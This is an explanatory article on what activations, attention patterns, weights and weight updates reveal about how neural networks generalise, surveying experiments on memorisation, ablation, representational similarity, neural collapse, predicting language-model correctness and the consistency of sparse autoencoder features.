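# Activations, attention and weight updates in explaining how neural networks generalise

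## What are activations, attention patterns, weights and weight updates?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many rounds of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by an engineer. The procedure changes them in small steps until the network's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the right ones. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output.

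A network generalises when it also behaves well on inputs outside its training data. Researchers still only partly understand why trained networks so often do this, and why they sometimes fail in ways that no earlier test revealed. To find out, they record activations and study what information these carry. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, they also record attention patterns, the numbers that govern how much each position in a text draws on the others. They also study the weights and the updates that produced them during training. Whether activations alone would be enough depends on what one counts as an activation and what one wants to explain.

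### A layer and an attention head

The basic unit of a network is the layer. A layer takes a vector x (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result:

h = φ(Wx)

The vector h is the layer's activation, and the next layer takes it as input. Each row of W belongs to one neuron, and the corresponding entry of h is that neuron's value. Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (1, −1), and x = (1, 2). Then Wx = (1, −1). If φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, then h = (1, 0). Most layers also add a constant vector, the bias, before applying φ, but this makes no difference to anything below.

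Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activation vectors rather than as a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds the causal condition that a feature's activation must affect how the network behaves with respect to the concept it tracks.

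A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and whatever the earlier layers have added to it. Two kinds of layer add to this vector. Multilayer perceptrons, which have the form h = φ(Wx) followed by multiplication by a second matrix, work on each position separately. Attention layers, which each consist of several attention heads running in parallel, move information between positions.

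A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. From the residual-stream vector xᵢ at position i it computes a query, and from the vector xⱼ at every available position j it computes a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The dot product of query and key, divided by √d, where d is the length of these vectors, gives a score sᵢⱼ. The division comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Its authors suspected that large scores would leave training with gradients too small to be useful. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

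Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

These numbers are the attention pattern. If three positions are available and their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the pattern is about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a model that writes text from left to right, the available positions are i itself and everything before it. Finally the head mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream:

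xᵢ ← xᵢ + W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Elhage and colleagues point out that, in this formula, W_Q and W_K determine where a head draws information from, while W_V and W_O determine what it carries over and in what form. An attention pattern records only where the head draws from, so two heads with identical patterns may move entirely different information. Current models often use variants of this scheme, such as the grouped-query attention that Barez and colleagues mention in Llama 3, but most analyses start from the classical form.

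### What fixes what

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into training: the architecture, the data, the task (a quantity to minimise) and the learning rule, in which it includes the weights' random starting values. Together these produce the final weights. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and they act on each new input to produce activations and attention patterns specific to that input.

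An attention pattern is a computed value like any other. Its formula contains only residual-stream vectors and fixed weight matrices, so anyone who has the weights and the input can calculate it. The phrase "activations alone" can therefore be used in two senses. The narrow sense covers neuron values and residual-stream vectors. The broad sense covers everything the network computes in a forward pass, its single run from input to output, including queries, keys, values and attention patterns. Under the broad sense, only the weights and their updates are left to add anything. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether activations suffice may result from people using the phrase in different senses, though not all of it does.

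Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient of a training run, while researchers in most sciences can't measure what they study so completely. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden.

### How an update is built from activations

Weights and activations are more closely tied than the order "training first, inputs later" suggests, because training itself runs on activations. Take a layer whose output before the nonlinearity is z = Wx, and let L be the loss, a number that measures how far the network's final output is from the target. Changing the single weight Wᵢⱼ affects only zᵢ, and does so in proportion to xⱼ. By the chain rule,

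∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · xⱼ

Write δ for the vector of the derivatives ∂L/∂zᵢ. This is the layer's error signal, which the backpropagation algorithm computes by working backwards from the loss. The whole gradient is then

∂L/∂W = δ xᵀ

This is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, ΔW = −η δ xᵀ, where η is the learning rate. This update has rank one, so the change it makes to the layer's output depends only on the input's component along x and lies along δ. For a batch of examples, the gradient is the average of these products, one per example, as *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) shows in matrix form.

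Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, add these steps up over a whole training run. After plain gradient descent, a layer's weights equal its starting weights plus a sum of outer products, one for every training input the layer received:

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ, with eₜ = −η δₜ

They trace the underlying mathematics to the 1960s. The formula is exact for plain gradient descent, but not for optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately. It still shows that a recording of the forward pass up to this layer lacks one of the two factors in every term of the sum. The recording contains the incoming activation xₜ but not the error signal, which depends on the target and on the layers above.

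A single neuron with no nonlinearity is enough to show the effect on new inputs. If its weights are w = (1, 0) and the training input is x = (1, 2), the output is w·x = 1. The target is 3, so the error signal is 1 − 3 = −2, and the loss, half the squared error, is L = ½(1 − 3)² = 2. The gradient is −2 times x, or (−2, −4). At a learning rate of 0.1, the update is (0.2, 0.4) and the new weights are (1.2, 0.4). The output on x rises from 1 to 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, halfway to the target, and the loss falls to 0.5.

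Now take x′ = (2, −1), an input that was not used in training. The neuron's output on x′ was 2 before the step, and it is still 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 afterwards. The update doesn't change this output because x and x′ are orthogonal, with dot product 2 − 2 = 0. In general, the step changes the output on any input u by −ηδ(x·u), which here is 0.2 times the dot product of u and the training input. Irie and colleagues note that when an input to a full layer is orthogonal to everything the layer received in training, only the starting weights contribute to the output.

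On the input (2, 1), the neuron's output was 2 before the step, the same as on x′. After the step it is 2.8, while the output on x′ is unchanged. An observer could have predicted this difference from the two inputs, the training example and its error, but not from the outputs before the step, which were identical. Prediction is harder in a deep network, because a later layer's inputs are the activations of earlier layers, which training is changing at the same time. Two images whose activations overlap little at the start of training may overlap a great deal later.

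### Generalisation, and why a good fit does not explain it

The usual measure of generalisation is the generalisation gap, which Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022) define in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization* as the loss on test data minus the loss on training data. A small gap does not guarantee good performance, since a network that guesses at random on both sets has almost no gap. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that classical learning theory assumes training and test examples are drawn independently from one source. Generalisation under that assumption is called in-distribution, while generalisation to inputs from a different source is called out-of-distribution.

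Models with different weights can perform almost identically on one test and very differently on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on the same recordings, changing only the random seed, which here mainly affected the order of the examples and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out speech from the same corpus, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On a different corpus they spanned 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on the first corpus had the highest on the second.

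Even in distribution, success on the training data explains very little. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard demonstration, using an image network with about 1.65 million weights and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Trained on the true labels, without the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting, the network classified 100% of the training pictures and 85.75% of the test pictures correctly. When retrained with the same settings on random labels, it again matched 100% of the training labels but scored 9.78% on the test pictures, which is chance. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories.

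Whatever separates 85.75% from 9.78% cannot be something that the two runs had in common. That rules out the architecture by itself, the number of weights, the optimiser and the perfect training score. It also rules out explanations that appeal only to how limited the network's range of possible functions is, because a network that can fit random labels is not limited in the relevant way. What did differ was the labels and, through them, the final weights and the activations that those weights produce. So the experiment narrows the search without favouring activations over weights. (The same lesson appears within a single run in grokking, where test accuracy climbs long after training accuracy is close to perfect.)

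When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The network was evidently learning the remaining pattern while memorising the exceptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems of classical theory remain true but their conditions do not hold here, so the network's success on real labels lacks its usual explanation.

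### Three things an explanation might do

One task of an explanation is to predict how the network will behave on new inputs before it is run on them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats such prediction as a possible benefit of understanding a model's internals, but concedes that failures of generalisation are hard to detect with current methods. Another task is to describe the mechanism, the part of the computation that produces the behaviour. The last is to account for selection, that is, why training arrived at this mechanism when others would have fitted the data equally well.

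Attention patterns can predict what a model will do while being a poor guide to how it does it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, or accept it only if the brackets nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On strings with equal counts in the wrong order, some models followed one rule and some the other. Certain attention patterns, recorded on ordinary strings only, predicted which models would follow the nesting rule. Yet when the researchers disabled the attention heads that produced these patterns, some of the heads turned out to have been working against that rule. This result bears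 on a long-running dispute over whether attention patterns explain what models do.

Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism researchers have located and confirmed by experiment may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour. Even a correct description of that mechanism would then give wrong predictions in cases where the others determine the behaviour.

Selection is the task that interpretability research has studied least. Simon and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and have said less about how and why they form. The candidate explanations for selection lie partly outside the network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a flexible model generalises if it has a soft preference for simpler solutions among those that fit, and that long-standing theory already covers this.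 Sterkenburg and colleagues are not persuaded by such arguments. They reply that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of whole classes of models, and that nobody has proved a comparable link between the simplicity of an individual model and generalisation.

The optimiser may not be what selects weights that generalise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, imagine drawing weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. They prove that even this generalises, provided that a much smaller network could have represented the true rule. A small network fits inside a large one in exponentially many ways, so settings equivalent to the small network take up far more volume than settings that fit the data but generalise badly. On this account, much of the bias towards good solutions comes from the architecture. But the proof's condition is an assumption about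 the data, and no one could carry out such a draw in practice. The result shows how little an optimiser might need to contribute, but finding out how much real optimisers contribute requires following the weight updates.

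## What can activations reveal about generalisation?

The strongest argument for studying activations is that an input affects a network's output only through them. Once the network has computed a layer's activations (in a transformer, the residual stream at all positions), every later layer works from those values alone. Two inputs with identical activations at any layer must therefore get the same output. Recording the activations shows which distinctions between inputs survive at each layer and which are lost.

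Anyone who has only a network's weights must still run it to learn how it will treat a particular input. Researchers can also overwrite an activation partway through a run and see how the output changes. This tests whether the network uses the information that recorded activations contain. The test requires more than a recording, because the altered value must pass through the remaining weights.

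### Removing units from a network

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tried to distinguish memorising networks from generalising ones by damaging them. They reasoned that storing thousands of unrelated labels takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a rule, so removing part of the network at random should be more likely to hurt one that has memorised.

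They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer one on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, shuffling various fractions of the labels. They then ablated units in random order, setting each to zero and keeping it there, and tracked accuracy on the training data. (Test accuracy would not have been useful, because a network that has learned random labels does no better than chance on test data.) Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, though shuffling more labels didn't always make the loss faster. Units are only one choice of direction in activation space, so the researchers also added random noise to all units at once. Accuracy again fell more in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels.

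The pattern also held among networks that were not forced to memorise. Of 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 models with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When the researchers used this area to choose among 48 settings at a time, they picked one of the five best 83% of the time, but the very best only 13% of the time. This method needs no held-out data, but it predicts only a network's average accuracy and doesn't show what the network computes or which inputs it will get wrong.

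Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can make a memorising network harder to detect by ablation. Memorising networks trained with dropout tolerated ablation up to roughly the fraction of units switched off in training, then deteriorated quickly. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues suggest that such a network can keep copies of the same information in several units, so performance matters across the whole range of ablation, not just when few units are removed.

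Their other finding counts against a more familiar way of reading activations, which is to look for units that respond to one class. They measured this class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average over all other classes. A unit averaging 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. If selective units did the important work, ablating them should do the most damage. In the digit networks the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. A unit that fires only for cats looks like part of an account of how the network recognises cats, yet the network may manage equally well without it. The study covered selectivity for classes, not for other features, and tested generalisation only in distribution.

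In *Dissecting Representation Structure in Vision Transformers*, Nguyen and Cheung (2026) report that the entropy of a vision transformer's features, a summary statistic for how varied they are, reliably indicates how well the model generalises.

### Do networks that generalise resemble one another?

If several networks learn the same rule from different random starts, their activations might be expected to have something in common. Comparing them neuron by neuron doesn't work, because the fifth neuron of one network has no particular counterpart in another. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared whole layers instead. Let L₁ and L₂ hold two layers' activations on the same inputs, with one row per neuron. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weightings w and s that make wᵀL₁ and sᵀL₂ as strongly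 correlated as possible, then looks for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found. This gives a list of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. The distance between the layers is

d = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ

where the weights αᵢ sum to one and are larger for directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

The researchers trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on one fixed set of random labels. In the early layers, all ten were about equally similar, probably because any image network needs features such as edge detectors. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks differed from each other as much as either did from a generalising network, even though they had learned the same labels.

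On unseen images, outputs also distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on each kind of labelling and found that those with true labels largely agreed about new images. Those with random labels grew more confident during training while disagreeing more, and the label a given test image received was in effect a random draw that depended on the starting weights. But Morcos, Raghu and Bengio measured distances between hidden activations on training images, and these distances separated the two groups even though their outputs were nearly identical.

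They also found a correlation of −0.96 between distance and test accuracy. Much of this correlation may be due to width, because the networks they compared differed in width, and wider networks were both more alike and more accurate. It is therefore unclear how well distance could predict accuracy from training data alone.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) later showed, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that canonical correlation can't give meaningful similarities when a layer has more dimensions than there are data points. They proposed an alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), but it predicts out-of-distribution performance only moderately well. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by their predicted performance on an unfamiliar style of image. CKA's ranking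 had a correlation of 0.58 with the true ranking, compared with 0.23 for a measure based on canonical correlation.

Banerjee and colleagues' own score reached 0.88. It compares circuits, the sparse sets of neurons and connections through which a network makes a prediction. For each pair of image styles, it takes the average similarity between circuits for the same class and subtracts the average similarity between circuits for different classes. They argue that two networks can reach the same activations at a layer by different routes, which comparing that layer cannot reveal. They prove that the score's ranking stabilises as they sample more styles, but they assume that the score tracks accuracy and test this only by experiment. They also describe the method as working from weights alone, although the techniques they list for finding circuits include probing and causal tracing, which require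 running the network and reading or altering its activations. The result is therefore better evidence against comparing whole layers than against using activations. For language models, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also links the stability of a model's circuits to its performance on longer or differently structured inputs.

### Neural collapse

A much more regular pattern appears in the last layer before a classifier's output. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks of three designs on seven image datasets after the networks had stopped making training errors. The activations for each class clustered ever more tightly around their mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and spread out until every pair formed the same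 angle there, the widest possible. For C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten. The output weights for each class lined up with its mean, and the network came to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean. Test accuracy improved during this phase, and Papyan and colleagues concluded that neural collapse, their name for these changes, helps networks to generalise.

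Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, found that collapse still occurs when large networks train on randomly generated labels, so collapse alone doesn't show that a network will generalise. To explain this, they treat the last-layer activations as free variables that training can set to any value, reasoning that a large enough network can approximate any function. They prove that every arrangement with the lowest possible loss is collapsed, provided that each class has the same number of examples, there are at least as many dimensions as classes, and large values are penalised. The proof doesn't use the images, so the result holds whether or not the labels match them.

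Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, observed collapse on training images in many settings but never on new images. When they gave a CIFAR-10 network more training data, its test activations clustered more tightly and its training activations less tightly, though they note that this depends on stopping training at a finite point. They also trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, then retrained them to name eight specific classes. The more collapsed a network was before retraining, the worse it did afterwards, which makes sense if the first round of training had been pushing the activations for all animals towards a single point.

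Collapse therefore helps to explain why training arrives at a certain geometry, but good and bad solutions share that geometry. Finer measurements of the same layer do give some information about generalisation. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence that memorising mislabelled examples loosens the clusters. In *Distribution of Classification Margins* (Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues, 2021), the margins, which measure how far the right class outscores the others, were larger for true labels than for random ones.

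### A theory built on active neurons

Zhang and Sui (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective*, try to derive the benefit of more data from the way neurons come into use. They consider one layer of N neurons with ReLU. A neuron whose output is zero receives no gradient, so in their account it learns only from the examples that activate it. Let Dᵢ be the number of the D training examples that have activated neuron i, and suppose that each example activates about c neurons. Their central hypothesis is that the next example activates neuron i with probability

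pᵢ = (Dᵢ + b) / (D + bN/c)

Neurons that have been active often are more likely to be active again, while the positive constant b gives unused neurons a chance. Adding up these probabilities over the unused neurons gives the rate at which they come into use. Solving the resulting differential equation gives the number that have been active at least once:

K(D) ≈ N [1 − (bN / (cD + bN))ᵇ]

With N = 1,000, c = 10 and b = 1, half the neurons have come into use after 100 examples and 90% after 900.

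Zhang and Sui next argue that the counts Dᵢ follow a power law with an exponent α between 0 and 1. They assume that a neuron contributes a high loss, like that of an untrained network, until it has learned from enough examples, and a near-optimal loss afterwards. Averaging over neurons gives

L(D) ≈ L_opt + A / D^(1−α)

where L_opt is the near-optimal loss and A does not depend on D. The loss falls as a power of the amount of data, as it does in experiments on scaling. They also derive a sharp transition, on a logarithmic scale, when D is near bN/c.

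The power-law step is doubtful because it balances neurons whose activation count rises from k to k + 1 against neurons whose count falls back, and a count of past activations can't fall. Zhang and Sui leave open why activations cluster in this way, how L_opt depends on the size of the network, how to combine several layers, and why a transformer's shape matters so little to its performance.

A bigger gap in explaining generalisation is that the labels appear nowhere in pᵢ or K(D), so unless they alter b or c, the theory predicts the same neuron counts for true and random labels. It accounts for good performance only by assuming that a neuron with enough examples reaches a near-optimal loss, which is close to what needed explaining. At best, it predicts how average loss changes as the amount of learnable data grows.

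### Predicting when a language model is right

The best current evidence that activations reveal something about generalisation concerns individual answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct can be used to predict if an answer is correct when the prompt differs from those used to study the model.

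They begin with a hypothesis about the steps of a task. To decide whether a price lies between two bounds, for example, a model might compare it with each bound and answer yes if it passes both tests. The result of each comparison is then an intermediate variable, and the researchers search for the directions in activation space that carry it. They run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, record the residual-stream vector r at the same place in both, and swap part of one for part of the other:

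r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length one. An optimiser adjusts Q until the swap changes the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts. If replacing the activations along a few of these directions with those from a prompt whose price is too high changes the answer from yes to no, those directions evidently carry the comparison. This part of the work describes a mechanism, within the limits of the hypothesis.

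Huang and colleagues then use the directions to make predictions in two ways. In counterfactual simulation, they take the variable's value from a new prompt and insert it into runs on several prompts that the model answers correctly. The score is the share of runs in which the output changes as it should. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer to the new prompt in some other way. Value probing takes less compute. A linear classifier is trained to predict the variable's value from correctly answered prompts, and its confidence on the new prompt is the score.

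The comparison methods were the model's own output probabilities and a probe, which is a linear classifier trained to predict correctness from activations at the prompt's last token. The table gives results for one change of prompt in each of the five tasks. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and change | Best output-probability score | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
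|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Pick the name that is not repeated, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Name a city's country, unusual examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refuse questions on Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest under eight of the ten changes tested. It had no such lead on familiar prompts, where the probe scored 0.955 on the price task and simulation scored 0.907. But when the currency was changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627. The probe had presumably learned features that correlated with correct answers in the original prompts but didn't help produce them.

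The method requires a hypothesis about the task, and its lead was small on the exam questions, where the researchers understood little beyond the multiple-choice format. It can also depend on extracting the final answer from the model's text. A version that instead used the probabilities of the first output tokens scored only 0.624 on the price task with the new currency. Some early-layer directions passed the swapping test for causal influence but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Because the model must process the new prompt first, the method can check an answer but can't forecast behaviour.

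Follow-up work has found weaker signals in more open-ended settings. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) applies something like the 2018 ablation test to single answers, measuring how well each withstands small internal interventions. Correct answers withstood them better on average for every model and dataset tested, but in one test with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the measure scored only about 0.62 on the scale used above at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

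*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem, which is to decide whether a model that correctly answered an olympiad mathematics question would still be right if the question changed slightly. In preliminary tests, a probe on activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier using the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither used causal directions like those Huang and colleagues found. Finding such directions would require a hypothesis about the steps the model takes, and it is hard to see what that hypothesis would be for an olympiad problem.

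## What do activations alone leave unexplained?

A unit's activations on the training data can leave its output on a new input completely undetermined. Suppose a unit with no nonlinearity outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ = x₂ in every training example. In an image classifier, x₁ might track the shape of a cow and x₂ the grass around it, if every cow in the training photographs stood on grass. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) make the unit output x₁, x₂ and their average, respectively, so its activations on the training data are the same in all three cases. On the new input (1, 0), a cow on a beach, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0.5.

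Any other weights that sum to one would fit the training data too, and the output on (1, 0) would be w₁, which could be any number. Gradient descent adds only multiples of the training inputs, which here are all multiples of (1, 1), so it changes both weights equally and preserves their difference. If the target is the common value of x₁ and x₂, a unit that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while one that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1). The response to the cow on the beach therefore depends on the starting weights, which cannot be determined from the trained unit's activations on the training data.

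Recording the activation on (1, 0) as well would tell the units apart. Because each unit is linear, recordings on any two inputs that aren't multiples of each other are enough to work out both weights. But the new recording is the behaviour the researcher wanted to predict. The researcher would also have to think of a cow on a beach in advance, and nobody can run a large network on every input that might matter.

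Real networks sometimes contain more clues than this unit does, such as the attention patterns in the bracket experiment. But to find those clues, the researchers needed many trained models whose behaviour on unusual strings they could measure.

### Features of the activations

Even with unlimited recordings, a researcher must still decide how to divide the activations into features. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a much longer list z of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

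z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ makes every entry of z non-negative and most of them zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², often with a penalty that keeps z sparse. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in activation space. Many researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one feature that the network uses.

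In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a general reason to doubt this. They argued that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model, which are the ones its later computations use. Features of the activations capture the statistical structure of the recorded vectors, for instance by allowing the shortest description of them. The researchers described four cases in which the two kinds of feature differ.

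Suppose a network computes a function of two inputs, x and y, and all its data happen to lie on a complicated curve. The network may treat x and y as unrelated and make no use of the curve. The curve will still appear in the activations, because they are transformed copies of the data, and an analyst could easily mistake it for part of the mechanism. The analyst would then expect the network to go wrong on inputs off the curve, but it would compute the same function there.

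A dictionary of features can also be wrong even when the network uses the structure in its activations. If the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, an autoencoder might cover the curve with 500 latents, one for each short stretch. The network might instead use 100 directions that are coarser over most of the curve but much finer in the few places that matter for its task. We can't tell where those places are from the shape of the curve.

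In the case that bears most directly on generalisation, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents will learn the four compounds, because then only one latent is active per input instead of two. (Separate features can be sparser in richer settings. If ten colours and ten shapes were present at once, 100 compound latents would be active, compared with 20 separate ones.) The same four latents would describe a second network equally well if its later layers treated each compound as its own category. Yet the first network might cope with a blue triangle because it reads colour separately, while the second would have no rule for one.

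### A layer that approximates x²

The remaining case is worth working through with numbers. A layer receives a single number x, has ten ReLU units, and combines them into an output close to x². For x between 0 and 10, one set of weights that does this gives the units the values

aᵢ = max(0, x − i),  i = 0, 1, …, 9

and the output

y = a₀ + 2a₁ + 2a₂ + … + 2a₉

At x = 3 the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), so y = 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is exact at whole numbers and at most 0.25 too high between them.

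Later layers receive only y, which depends on just one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, c = (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changes to the activations at right angles to c therefore have no effect on those layers. For example, adding (2, −1, 0, …, 0) to the activations above gives (5, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), and the output is still 5 + 2 + 2 = 9.

The activations alone do not identify c. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, a₀ has a variance of 8.33 and a₉ a variance of only 0.03, because a₉ is nearly always zero. Yet c weights a₉ twice as heavily as a₀. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. Its first direction accounts for about 96% of the variance and lies about 36 degrees from c. The Apollo researchers expect that a sparse autoencoder would also miss c.

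Finding c would not fully explain the network's behaviour either. Someone who labelled it "x squared" would predict an output of 9 at x = −3, but the actual output is 0 because every unit is zero there.

In such a small layer, anyone can read c off the output weights. The researchers therefore extend the example to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions of this kind. Each function uses ten neurons, so an average neuron takes part in 20 functions. Each function still has one direction that matters, but the functions' ten-dimensional spaces now overlap. An autoencoder would find many directions that seem related to one function or another. These might look quite interpretable without being the directions that later layers use.

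### One network, several dictionaries

These are thought experiments, but the hope they cast doubt on has a consequence that researchers can test. If a network had a single list of features and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the latents one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

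Only 42% of the latents met this standard, and only 30% did for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run probably misses features that appear in others. The overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. An older design that penalises the total size of the latents' activations was more consistent across runs than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

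The ambiguity in the cow and grass example also arises at a higher level, in the dictionaries used to describe activations. Several of them fit the same activations about equally well, and the random initialisation determines which one training produces.

A larger experiment makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them did less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable latents. The individual unstable latents differed between runs but together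 spanned much the same subspace, so the activations apparently determine the subspace but not how it is divided into latents.

Unstable latents have a small effect when averaged over ordinary text. This is only limited reassurance about generalisation, because a latent that rarely fires on ordinary text could still matter on an unusual input.

Training on more data also makes dictionaries more similar. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders with a reference trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. One trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well, but only 2% of its latents closely matched the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge as the data grows, provided that training finds an optimal solution and that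 all optimal solutions contain the same features. Dictionaries trained from different random starts still disagree, which suggests that one of these conditions fails in practice or that far more data is needed.

Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are right, since every run could find the same feature of the activations. Checking whether they are right requires activations whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true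 directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

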